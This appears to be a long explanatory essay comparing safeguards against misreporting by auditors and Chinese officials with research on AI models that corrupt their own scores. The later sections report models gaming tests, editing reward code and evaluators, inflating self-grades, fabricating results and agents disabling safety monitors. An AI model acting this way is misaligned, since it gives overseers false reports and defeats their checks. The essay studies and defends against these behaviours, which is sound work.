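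The timing suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants drifted down during the first year, as one would expect if they were getting cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But nobody randomized the bonus's start. In the first year, when their pay was flat, auditors at reformed plants already reported higher pollution than auditors at the other plants, so the other parts of the reform must have had some effect without the bonus.

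The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors in a longer one. The researchers drew the lots and raised the money themselves. A permanent scheme would need an office to do both, and plants that could no longer influence their auditor would then have a reason to influence that office. The plants also still knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could game it by running their cleaning equipment that day, and no reform of the auditor's pay would prevent this.

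### Survey teams in Chinese counties

The measurers in Gujarat were private firms looking for work, but in a Chinese county, as in the provinces, they are subordinates of leaders whose promotion depends on growth. County leaders control the staff and budget of the local statistics bureau, so they can order it to report a particular number, or get firms to overstate their income. Some have had firms pay extra tax and later refunded it, which would also mislead anyone who checks growth against tax receipts.

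In May 2009 China's National Bureau of Statistics and other central authorities announced punishments, from a warning to dismissal, for leaders who falsified data, retaliated against people who exposed falsification, or failed to notice serious distortions in their own county's figures. The last provision made it harder for leaders to blame a subordinate. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, studied the aftermath in 1,779 counties.

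The rules applied everywhere, but only 40 percent of the counties had someone likely to enforce them. In 2005 the national bureau had placed its own survey teams in those counties to collect data on prices, household incomes and grain output. The bureau appointed and paid the team members, and county leaders had no authority over them. From 2009 the teams also checked the county's statistics and could report directly to Beijing.

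### Two leaders and one promotion

Nian's model has two county leaders competing for one promotion, which goes to whoever reports the higher growth. Each leader's reported growth is

*G* = *e* + *m* + luck,

where *e* is real development and *m* is faked growth. Both cost effort, and a leader has only so much of it. A survey team discovers the faking with probability *q*. The superior then subtracts the faked growth from the leader's figure and punishes him by λ for each faked point.

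Let *B* be what one more point of reported growth is worth to the leader through a better chance of promotion. A real point is then worth *B*. A faked point helps only if nobody discovers it, and costs λ if somebody does, so it is worth

*B*(1 − *q*) − λ*q*.

The following numbers are invented, with λ set at 5.

| County | *q* | Value of a real point | Value of a faked point | Faked as a share of real |
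|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey team | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Survey team | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Survey team under local influence | 0.2 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Survey team, more ambitious leader | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

A team should therefore reduce faking, but less so where local leaders can influence it. It should also do less where the leader cares more about promotion, because the same punishment weighs less against a larger prize. (In a second version of the model, discovery rules the leader out for promotion altogether, and the predictions point the same way.)

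The model also predicts that leaders will put the effort they save on faking into real development, because it assumes they have a fixed amount of effort to spend. In the worked example of the disabled detector, honest work and faking did not compete for effort, so a stronger detector reduced faking without adding any honest work. Whether a safeguard improves performance as well as reporting therefore has to be tested empirically.

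### A fall of 0.58 points

Nian used the growth of night lights as the independent measure of economic growth and estimated, in essence,

reported growth = *a* × light growth + β × *T* + county constant + year constant.

*T* is 1 for a county with a survey team in the years after the reform, and 0 otherwise. The county constant removes lasting differences between counties, and the year constant removes changes common to all of them. Suppose reported growth exceeds what lights imply by 3.0 points in both groups before 2009, and afterwards the excess is 1.9 points in counties with a team and 2.5 points in counties without one. Then β is (1.9 − 3.0) − (2.5 − 3.0), or −0.6. β excludes the half-point fall common to both groups, which could have any cause.

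The actual estimate was −0.58 percentage points, about 5 percent of average reported growth. The two groups had moved together before 2009, but the gap opened immediately after the reform and lasted.

Counties with teams were larger than the others, so they might have changed for reasons unrelated to the teams. Nian found in local gazetteers that most of the teams had grown out of rural survey teams that the national bureau set up in 1984 to measure harvests. The bureau had chosen counties for those earlier teams by starting at a random place in a list and taking counties at a fixed interval after it. That selection is very unlikely to be related to which counties would fake their growth 25 years later. Using only the differences that come from the 1984 selection, Nian estimated a fall of 0.49 points, but the margin of error is wide, from almost nothing to nearly twice that.

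The teams of centrally paid statisticians arrived in these counties in 2005, but for four years they had no visible effect on the reported growth rate. An effect appeared only when they got the task of checking the rate and a way to get someone punished. Their independence was not sufficient, though it was presumably necessary, since the local bureaus had the same task after 2009 and answered to the leaders.

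Leaders who were in office both before and after 2009 changed their behaviour, and turnover did not rise, so the reform did not work by removing bad leaders either. The effect was smaller in provinces with weaker market institutions, where Nian expects local leaders to have more influence over the teams. It was also smaller under younger party secretaries, who had more promotions ahead of them. Both results match the model, though market institutions and age are rough stand-ins for what it describes.

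### Did the leaders work harder?

Nian found several signs of more real effort. In a sample of 97 counties, the yearly reports of governments with survey teams gave about a third more space to attracting business and to market reform, relative to the average, and no more space to social welfare. Lending to small firms rose by roughly a quarter, and the number of new firms rose by about 5 percent, though the second estimate fell just short of statistical significance. In later surveys, people born in the 1990s trusted local officials about 10 percent more if their county had a team. Convictions for corruption did not change, which suggests that faking growth and taking bribes are separate problems.

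But if leaders really did more for their economies, growth should have risen, yet the lights show little change. Nian argues that real growth also depends on luck, but good and bad luck should mostly cancel out over some 700 counties and nine years. The extra growth may have been too small to show up in the lights, or the new policies may have existed mainly in the reports. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian 2024), a later version of the paper, repeats both main findings and attributes the honesty to leaders' concern for their reputations.

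Local manipulation also continued after the reform. Liaoning and Inner Mongolia admitted to it years later, and China Daily reported in January 2024 that the Communist Party had only just listed statistical manipulation as a breach of its discipline. Another reform tried to bypass local officials by having firms report their data directly. *How can governments mitigate statistical data manipulation?* (2025) estimates that this reduced manipulation by about 15 percent of a standard deviation. That estimate relies on Benford's law, so it deserves less weight than Nian's.

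### Automatic air monitors

Auditors and survey teams can still be bribed or threatened, which is a reason to replace them with machines. China did this with air monitoring as part of the "war on pollution" it began in 2013. City officials had been reporting their own cities' air quality, and their superiors judged them partly on it. The central government had automatic stations built that sent readings straight to Beijing.

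*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Real pollution depends on traffic, factories and weather, which have no reason to change on exactly the day of the switch, so a sudden jump in readings in similar weather most likely comes from the reporting. On average, reported PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

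The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports an average rise of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, with higher readings in more than 70 percent of the cities. In 33 cities the rise was too large to be chance. A jump alone does not prove tampering, because a new instrument may read higher than an old one. But that difference should have been much the same everywhere, and the changes varied a great deal between cities. Part of the 35 percent rise may still be due to the equipment.

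In *Replication* (2024), Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney reproduced the results from the original data. The findings held when they rebuilt the weather data with additional stations and when they tried other ways of accounting for differences between places and times. They also checked satellite measurements for a jump on the day of the switch, which would mean that the air itself had become dirtier. They found none in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it.

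The false readings had also misled residents. After the switch, online searches for face masks rose by 200 percent and for air filters by 28 percent. Residents had apparently been protecting themselves less than they would have wished because they believed their city's figures.

### Cotton in the samplers

Local officials can still tamper with an automatic monitoring station if they can get inside it. In February 2016 an air monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an, a city in central China, moved to the top of a university building. Beijing controlled the station directly, a company from another city maintained it, and local officials had no right to enter. But they helped with the move, and Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that they used the occasion to copy the key and that they also learned the password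 to the monitors.

Over the following weeks, staff of the district's environmental protection bureau repeatedly let themselves in and stuffed cotton into the samplers. The cotton filtered the air before it reached the instruments, which still worked and sent their readings to Beijing every hour. This was tampering with the measurer's inputs, like the Greek ministry's false interest payment. Officials in Hanzhong, in the same province, sprayed water around their monitors to settle the dust. That is closer to gaming, because the air around the monitors was in fact cleaner.

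Comparison with neighbouring stations exposed the Xi'an officials' tampering. According to the court's evidence, as summarized by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, PM10 at the Chang'an station fell from 361 to 213 between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, probably because somebody had taken the cotton out, it rose from 188 to 426 within an hour, while readings at the other stations hardly changed. Specialists in Beijing noticed the low readings during an audit on 5 March. The staff went back on 7 and 9 March to delete the surveillance footage, but the readings were already in Beijing.

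In June 2017 a court convicted five people from Chang'an of disrupting a computer system and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. The bureau's director, He Limin, argued that he had only let it happen. He had told his staff to do whatever it took to lower the readings, and said he was under "immense pressure" because performance reviews depended on them. The court also convicted two officials from another district, Yanliang, for doing the same thing.

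Sensors and central control made this tampering easy to detect but did not prevent it. If one of a city's thirteen stations differs from the rest for long, it attracts attention. If the officials had blocked all thirteen by the same amount, comparing the stations would have shown little. The false readings still entered a published ranking of 74 cities before the police acted.

### Other business for the monitoring companies

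The central government tried to close the remaining gap in 2016 by taking the stations out of local control. The environment ministry chose six companies by tender to run nearly 1,500 of them. It paid the companies itself, assigned each one cities in several provinces, and barred them from working in their home cities. On paper, this resembles the Gujarat reform.

The cities could still hire the companies for other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) compares the contracts each city gave to the company running its monitors with those it gave to the other five. Most were for further environmental monitoring, such as stations in industrial zones. In 2015 the chance that a city and one of these companies signed a contract in a given quarter was 12.5 percent. After the handover, it rose by about 17 percentage points more for the company running the city's monitors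 than for the other five. A company that already has technicians in a city can do other work there cheaply, so the contracts alone are weak evidence of capture.

After a city signed such a contract, however, its monitors reported 3 to 5 percent less pollution, while satellites showed no significant change. Satellite estimates are less exact than ground readings and could miss a small real improvement. But cheap technicians don't explain why the increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the national congress of 2018, and so could still hope for promotion. Contracts did not increase under secretaries who were 58 or older. Fines for air pollution also became rarer at factories near the monitors than at distant ones, as one would expect if cities no longer needed clean factories to get good readings.

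This is capture by favour, without a threat, a copied key or perhaps even an explicit agreement. The ministry had ensured that the company's fee did not depend on the city, but the company could still earn income from other business with the city. A rule against such business would have removed the incentive, though Fisman and colleagues suspect it might also have discouraged companies from bidding. The effect may extend well beyond these contracts. In *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*, Xu, Li and Chen observe that official figures for fine particles have improved much more than satellite data since 2014.

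### Eighty percent, 5 percent and 35 percent

The headline numbers for these safeguards aren't comparable, because they are shares of different things. In Gujarat, 80 percent is the share of false compliance reports that disappeared. In Nian's study, 5 percent is a share of reported growth, most of which was real. If counties had been overstating growth by 1 point, the survey teams removed more than half of the exaggeration. If they had been overstating it by 2.3 points, as the comparison of local GDP with lights suggested, the teams removed about a quarter. The 35 percent for air monitors is also a share of the reported figure, and it doesn't show how much manipulation remained.

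The starting points also differed. Many Gujarat auditors had not been measuring at all, so almost any reason to take a sample would have produced a large improvement. The county statisticians did measure, but their leaders then raised the figures. The counties in Nian's comparison group also faced the new punishments, so the 0.58 points reflect only the effect of the survey teams, and the full effect of the 2009 reform may have been larger.

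Two effects can reasonably be compared because they concern the same kind of monitor in the same country. Automation raised reported particle pollution by about a third, and favours to the monitoring companies later lowered it by 3 to 5 percent where they occurred. By capturing the companies, local officials regained only a small part of what they had lost to automation, though a few percent can still decide a ranking. Fisman and colleagues also estimate that the air improved less in the more polluted cities that signed such contracts, and that the shortfall was about as large as the improvement automatic monitoring had brought elsewhere.

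The designs also deserve different degrees of trust. Gujarat used a true lottery, so its findings on reporting are the most secure. Nian's 1984 selection was close to a lottery, but its estimate is imprecise. The sensor study covers hundreds of stations in cities that switched on different dates, so it identifies the jump very well, but it provides less evidence about what happened afterwards. The link between contracts and readings is the weakest of these findings because cities chose when to sign.

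### From plants and counties to countries

In each of these cases, someone above the agent set up the safeguard. A court and a regulator had authority over Gujarat's plants, and Beijing had authority over the counties and cities. They could appoint the measurer, pay it and punish anyone who interfered. A national government has no such superior at home. The International Monetary Fund could censure Argentina, but it could not send a survey team to work in INDEC's offices. The Chinese results also don't show that China's national figures are reliable, because the teams that check the counties answer to the same bureau that publishes the national growth rate.

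Nian found the survey teams less effective under leaders with more to gain from promotion, and a president facing an election has more to gain than most county secretaries. Unlike a county, which could not abolish the survey teams, a national government can also change the law that created an independent measurer it dislikes.

Research on local governments outside China is a little closer to the case of a democratic state. Nian cites a study by Silvia Vannutelli which found that Italian towns managed their finances better with independent auditors than with ones the mayor had appointed. He also cites research from Puerto Rico, where predictable audits improved politicians' conduct in the short run but not in the long run. But these towns and municipalities also had a higher government above them.

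Backchecks may carry over to national deficits better than the arrangement that supported them. A deficit is calculated from thousands of entries from ministries, hospitals and regions. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of these and trace each one to its source, and a ministry would not know in advance which entries would be checked. If each entry had a 20 percent chance of being checked, a single false one, like the Greek interest payment, would usually go undetected, but an official who falsified ten would escape detection only about one time in nine. Auditors would need longer assignments than those in Gujarat, because it takes time to learn a government's accounts, and they would have to refuse all other work from the governments they check.

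## Experiments and incidents in which AI models corrupt their own scores

The safeguards in Gujarat and China had to work on people who already knew how to cheat, but researchers can choose what an AI model learns first and then watch what it does next. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on tasks that were easy to game. The models learned to game the tasks, and some went on to edit their own reward code, which they had not been trained to do. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites this result as a case of gaming that generalized to tampering.

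If models that learn to game their scores also tend to learn tampering, a developer who tolerates gaming makes tampering more likely.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) looked for even wider effects. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and gave the models hints about the exploits. The models learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models then reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from one bad behavior to others *emergent misalignment*.

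The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other behaviour. A likely explanation is that a model already associates cheating with bad conduct in general, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other. Permission to cheat would weaken that association.

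Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a smaller setup that anyone can inspect. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and again hinted at the exploits. Some exploits gamed the tests by fitting the answer to them, and others tampered with the tests by keeping them from running. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Across the training runs, they scored from 0.25 to 0.36 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

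The evidence for inoculation is still mixed. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Inoculation also leaves the developer with a model that cheats. When Jose and Stastny patched the exploits, the models neither cheated nor became more misaligned, so patching is the better remedy when the developer knows where the exploits are.

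### Models that grade themselves

A government that owns its statistical office measures its own performance. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, put two small language models in the same position. *Wireheading*, a term from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains, means stimulating one's own reward signal directly. The models answered a question or summarized a news article, then graded their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition this grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but an outside check determined the reward.

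The theory behind the experiment is simple. If honest work earns at most *r* per round and a model can always award itself 1, then inflating the grade gains it at least

1 − *r*

in each round. A model whose summaries deserve 0.2 therefore gains 0.8 by claiming full marks, and it has no reason to improve the summaries.

As predicted, when training used one model's grades for its own summaries as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. However, the models' grades for their summaries exceeded their accuracy by 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the exaggeration did not depend on the incentive. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clear, the models hardly overrated themselves unless their grades set the reward.

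This was tampering, because the grade no longer reflected the quality of the work. But the researchers asked the models for the grade and trained on it, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a model would learn to tamper this way by itself. Comparing the two conditions does separate the effect of the incentive from ordinary overconfidence. Cheating did not always replace the work, since the other model still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

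### An agent that could refill its own reward

Metoyer's experiment left the route for the agent to find. The agent was a small neural network, not a language model, and moved through a simulated grid of rooms. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned close to 1 if it was quick. To help it learn, Metoyer added a second reward modelled on hunger. The agent had three "needs", to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need *h* started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned reward whenever it reduced the total

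*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃².

At the start, *D* is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. The reward for each step is the fall in *D* during that step, so the rewards over a whole episode add up to *D* at the start minus *D* at the end. This total can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does. A capped reward like this might seem safe, because no agent can gain much from it.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that set all three needs to zero. This action tampered with an input, because the reward calculation stayed the same but used a false state. The best plan was to use the reset once or twice and still walk to the goal, which earned at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. Most agents still picked up the key, but few opened the door, presumably because their needs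 were already near zero and opening it earned little reward.

An agent choosing at random would press the reset on 14 percent of its steps. In some settings the trained agents pressed it less often than that, so the results don't show that all of them learned to tamper. Metoyer claims only that the agents failed to learn the task, behaved almost randomly, and were kept satisfied by the reset.

A charge for each press solved the problem, as the results for one setting show.

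| Cost per press | Training runs that learned the task | Steps spent on the reset (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low. But the penalty applied to every press, whereas no inspector of governments detects every offence. A corruptible helping reward was worse than none, since 11 of 20 runs learned the task without one.

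Agents could also game the same reward. When the needs grew quickly and there was no reset, many agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This lowered their total reward because their other needs went unmet. In a second task, agents without the reset stopped doing this during training, but the reset prevented learning in all 20 runs.

Testing many candidate rewards does not guarantee finding a sturdier one. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested 240 candidates in environments without a reset and selected the best by how well agents learned. Agents trained on one of the winners learned the task in all 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 once a reset was available. The search could not select against this failure because it never occurred during the search. INDEC's cross-checks had a similar weakness, in that they hindered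 outsiders but not the new managers.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting their harness, testing the new version and keeping it if it scores well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* examined the published records of four such systems, and of a fifth that does automated research. Nobody had asked these systems to tamper. In one example, two lines of a large, mostly harmless edit replaced the recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

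An AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, found at least one case of tampering in 18 percent of rounds in the most constrained system and 85 percent in the system with the highest rate. These figures are less alarming than they look because the study counts an edit as tampering even if nobody intended it and it did not raise the score. In the system with the lowest rate, nearly half of the findings concerned unclear records of which version or run had produced a result. In another system, however, 59 percent of the findings were in the part of the harness that evaluates results, which is much closer to corrupting a score.

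The auditor also makes mistakes. On a test set with planted edits, it found 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.937¹⁰,

or about 48 percent. The real rate is probably lower, because the researchers had written the harmless edits to resemble tampering. But it means that the share of rounds with a finding is a poor estimate of the share with real tampering.

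### What models do when nobody suggests cheating

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic office and programming tasks that they could complete honestly. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. The models exploited a weakness in the evaluation in 0 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. Tampering with the evaluation was one of the two most common exploits for several of the models with the highest rates, but across all the models, fabricating intermediate results to skip steps and using leaked answers were both more common.

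DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the highest cheating rate, shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly on examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and it cheated in only 0.6 percent of cases. Reinforcement learning is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though the models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also made the honest work harder without adding opportunities to cheat, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.2 percent of the harder ones. That increase is too small to be conclusive for a single model, but the pattern across all 13 is clear. All of them are older than today's leading models, so the rates themselves are out of date.

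Models tamper with their scores much more often when the scoring program is among the files they are supposed to edit. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two small open models to improve a machine-learning system's test score. The agents tried to change the scoring program in about half of the runs, without being told to. The rate was the same for both models, and the runs were split equally between two agent designs. Perhaps one design nearly always tried to change the program and the other hardly ever did, in which case the 50 percent rate reflects the designs more than any general tendency.

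Both studies found that simple protections work. Thaman cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by restricting access to files and checking results more strictly, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. Atinafu and Cohen scored the work with a copy of the evaluator that the agents could not reach, so changes to the evaluator no longer affected scores, although the typical run took 25 to 31 percent longer. This did not stop scripted attacks that used the test data during training, and a separate barrier was needed to block them.

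### A few bad examples

Models can also learn to cheat from other models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a short program checks the answer. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the checker file, while the researchers separately record whether it really solved the puzzle.

Eight models went through reinforcement learning on this task, and only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before repeating the reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping only solutions that passed the check, but a solution that corrupts the check also passes it, so the some 15,600 solutions they kept included about 190 cheats,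 or 1.2 percent. After the repeated reinforcement learning, one of the models cheated in 96 percent of its attempts, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated.

The models cheated in two ways. The model that reached 96 percent rewrote the checker so that every answer passed. One of the two models that had learned without examples changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. This is also tampering, because the target is an input to the check, but it is more like a government getting the definition of debt changed than inventing a figure.

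### Evidence from work and deployment

Experiments with built-in loopholes show what models can do, but there is less evidence from ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This bias in judgment resembles the overconfidence that Africa and Ting found when grades did not affect the reward, but it does not show tampering. Because of this bias, a developer who uses a model to grade its own work, or that of a closely related model, does not have an independent grader.

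In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding work. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### Motive

OpenAI's uncertainty suggests that a model's motive is harder to guess than an official's. An official's motive, such as He Limin's performance review in Xi'an, is usually clear. A model has no career or election at stake, and it may not be pursuing a high score.

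In Thaman's study, models whose reasoning was visible explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, typically describing the shortcut as efficient or practical. This is a little like the statistician who writes down the ministry's preferred guess without feeling that he is lying. However, a model's stated reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour.

The inoculation experiments suggest that something like motive still matters. Models cheated both with and without permission, but in two of the three studies, only the models that cheated without permission went on to misbehave elsewhere. Someone who sees only the corrupted scores cannot tell the two groups apart. The same is partly true of officials. A statistician who openly adopts a lenient method may publish the same number as one who has learned to deceive by hiding a false entry.

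Researchers can also switch a model's incentive on and off, as Africa and Ting did by changing whether the grade counted. By contrast, Nian had to use the age of China's party secretaries as a proxy for their ambition.

### Foresight

The economic models of corruption do not describe agents like Metoyer's well. A minister can work out what he would gain from a false figure before anyone has falsified one, but these agents had to find the reset by chance and learn from what followed, and they ended up with less reward than they could have earned by finishing the task. In a simplified version of the task, a perfect planner would stop pressing the reset once the penalty for each press was slightly more than 0.01. The trained agents did not learn the task reliably until the penalty reached some level between 0.01 and 0.1. A principal who sets the penalty just high enough to deter a rational official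 may therefore set it too low for a trained agent.

Language models fall somewhere in between. They can read a scoring program, notice a weakness and plan around it within a single task, as some did in Thaman's tests. But most of the models in the number puzzle settled on cheating only after learning from another model's examples. Relying on this limitation would be unwise, since more capable models will presumably need fewer examples.

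Agents can also use foresight to avoid reward hacking. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built agents that predict how learning from a new experience would change their future behaviour. The agent simulates its training with and without the experience, compares the outcomes using its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a worse outcome. This applies one of the remedies from the causal analysis of reward tampering.

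Suppose the agent's estimate of how well any behaviour serves the real goal is never wrong by more than ε. The agent compares two such estimates, so the comparison can be off by at most 2ε, and the agent will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than that. If ε is 3 points, for example, it rejects anything that would lower its performance by more than 6. In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true goal, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws. But the agent first needs experience without any cheating in it, or its estimate will not distinguish the task from the exploit. For the grid worlds, the researchers had to build a separate version with the exploit removed, which they could do only because they knew what the exploit was.

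### Repetition

Differences among officials help to protect a statistic. Guillermo Moreno had to replace several statisticians before Argentina's index changed. A developer runs many copies of one model, so a habit that training instils appears in all of them. In the number puzzle, the model that cheated in 96 percent of its attempts was not working alongside any honest agents.

Repetition also makes a cheat easier to notice, but the cheat can still survive from one version to the next. In two of the self-improving systems, the best agents at the end of the run still had an average of 5.2 tampering findings in one system and 3.5 in the other. Some of the tampering dated from the first ten rounds and had survived for dozens more. Selection may even favour such edits, since an inflated score makes a version look like an improvement.

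Governments have a partial remedy for this because successors are often rivals. Greece's new government in 2004, for example, had a political incentive to expose its predecessor's deficits. Replacing an AI model creates no such incentive, and a new model trained on the old one's output may inherit its cheating. Developers therefore have to arrange an independent check, such as having people or an unrelated model review the training data before the new model learns from it.

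### Running the same agent again

A developer can rerun a model with its evaluator locked to see roughly what it would have scored without tampering. Atinafu and Cohen ran the same agents with the evaluator open and with it locked. Nobody can do this for the price index INDEC produced in Buenos Aires in January 2007. In the number puzzle, the researchers could also compare every reported success with the true answer, while the economists who studied China's counties had to infer misreporting from night lights.

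Repeated runs also reveal rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1 percent of runs, 300 runs will catch it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰,

or about 95 percent. At the $5 to $50 that Thaman paid per run, this would cost between $1,500 and $15,000, which is very little for a large developer. The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Africa and Ting note that leading models are getting better at recognizing tests, and a model that cheats only outside them would pass any number of runs. The Gujarat plants had the same advantage, because they knew when the auditor would come.

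A developer also needs to know the right answer. Unlike a number puzzle, a research report or a long piece of software may not have one, in which case a rerun only produces a second unverified result. Hong's finding suggests that asking the model to judge the two results would not solve this problem.

The developer can also inspect the model, but its answers are a poor guide. Jose and Stastny trained one model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a helpful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when questioned, so it seemed to have permission to cheat in advance. An interviewer would have expected it to become less misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, but when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

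Some protections are still much easier to arrange against a model than against a ministry. The agent in these experiments cannot threaten the scoring program or offer it other work, as Chinese cities did with the companies that ran their air monitors. The program cannot be prosecuted for reporting a bad result, and the developer can keep it out of the agent's reach. But the developer controls these protections, and outsiders cannot repeat a run or check whether the scoring program was locked unless the developer lets them.

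## Outside review of AI companies: who chooses, pays and admits the evaluator

AI companies publish reports on how dangerous their models are and run most of the tests behind these reports themselves. Few of the customers, investors and governments that rely on the results could test a model on their own. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen because the company has agreed to them, or has commissioned and paid for them. Much of the public record of such evaluations comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

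### The first review

In October 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, assessed whether its models might act against people's intentions in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. It released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

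METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR conducted the review. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, asked further questions in writing, and interviewed key employees. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it.

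Anthropic then showed METR which passages it planned to remove from the public version and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The cuts were small and covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR thought they were justified.

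METR agreed that the risk was low, and its comments led to improvements in Anthropic's report. A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published review listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of the others. But a reader who sees only the final report doesn't learn how much of Anthropic's first argument failed. In its next two reviews, METR therefore assessed the original and revised reports separately and recommended that people read its review of the original.

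### Right conclusions on weak evidence

In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low but not negligible risk, but it was less satisfied with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Anthropic's tests of the model's conduct had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognized the tests. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

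METR's criticism became sharper in May, when it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

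An invented example shows why sample size matters. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and all of them say no. If 14 percent of the whole staff would have said yes, a random sample of 20 would still all say no about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which favoured its conclusion. But METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised report, and a willingness to correct the mistake is some evidence that the mistake was honest.

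METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The report also relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic did not publish, and METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

On 20 October 2026 METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. That section covers models that act against their developers' intentions. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

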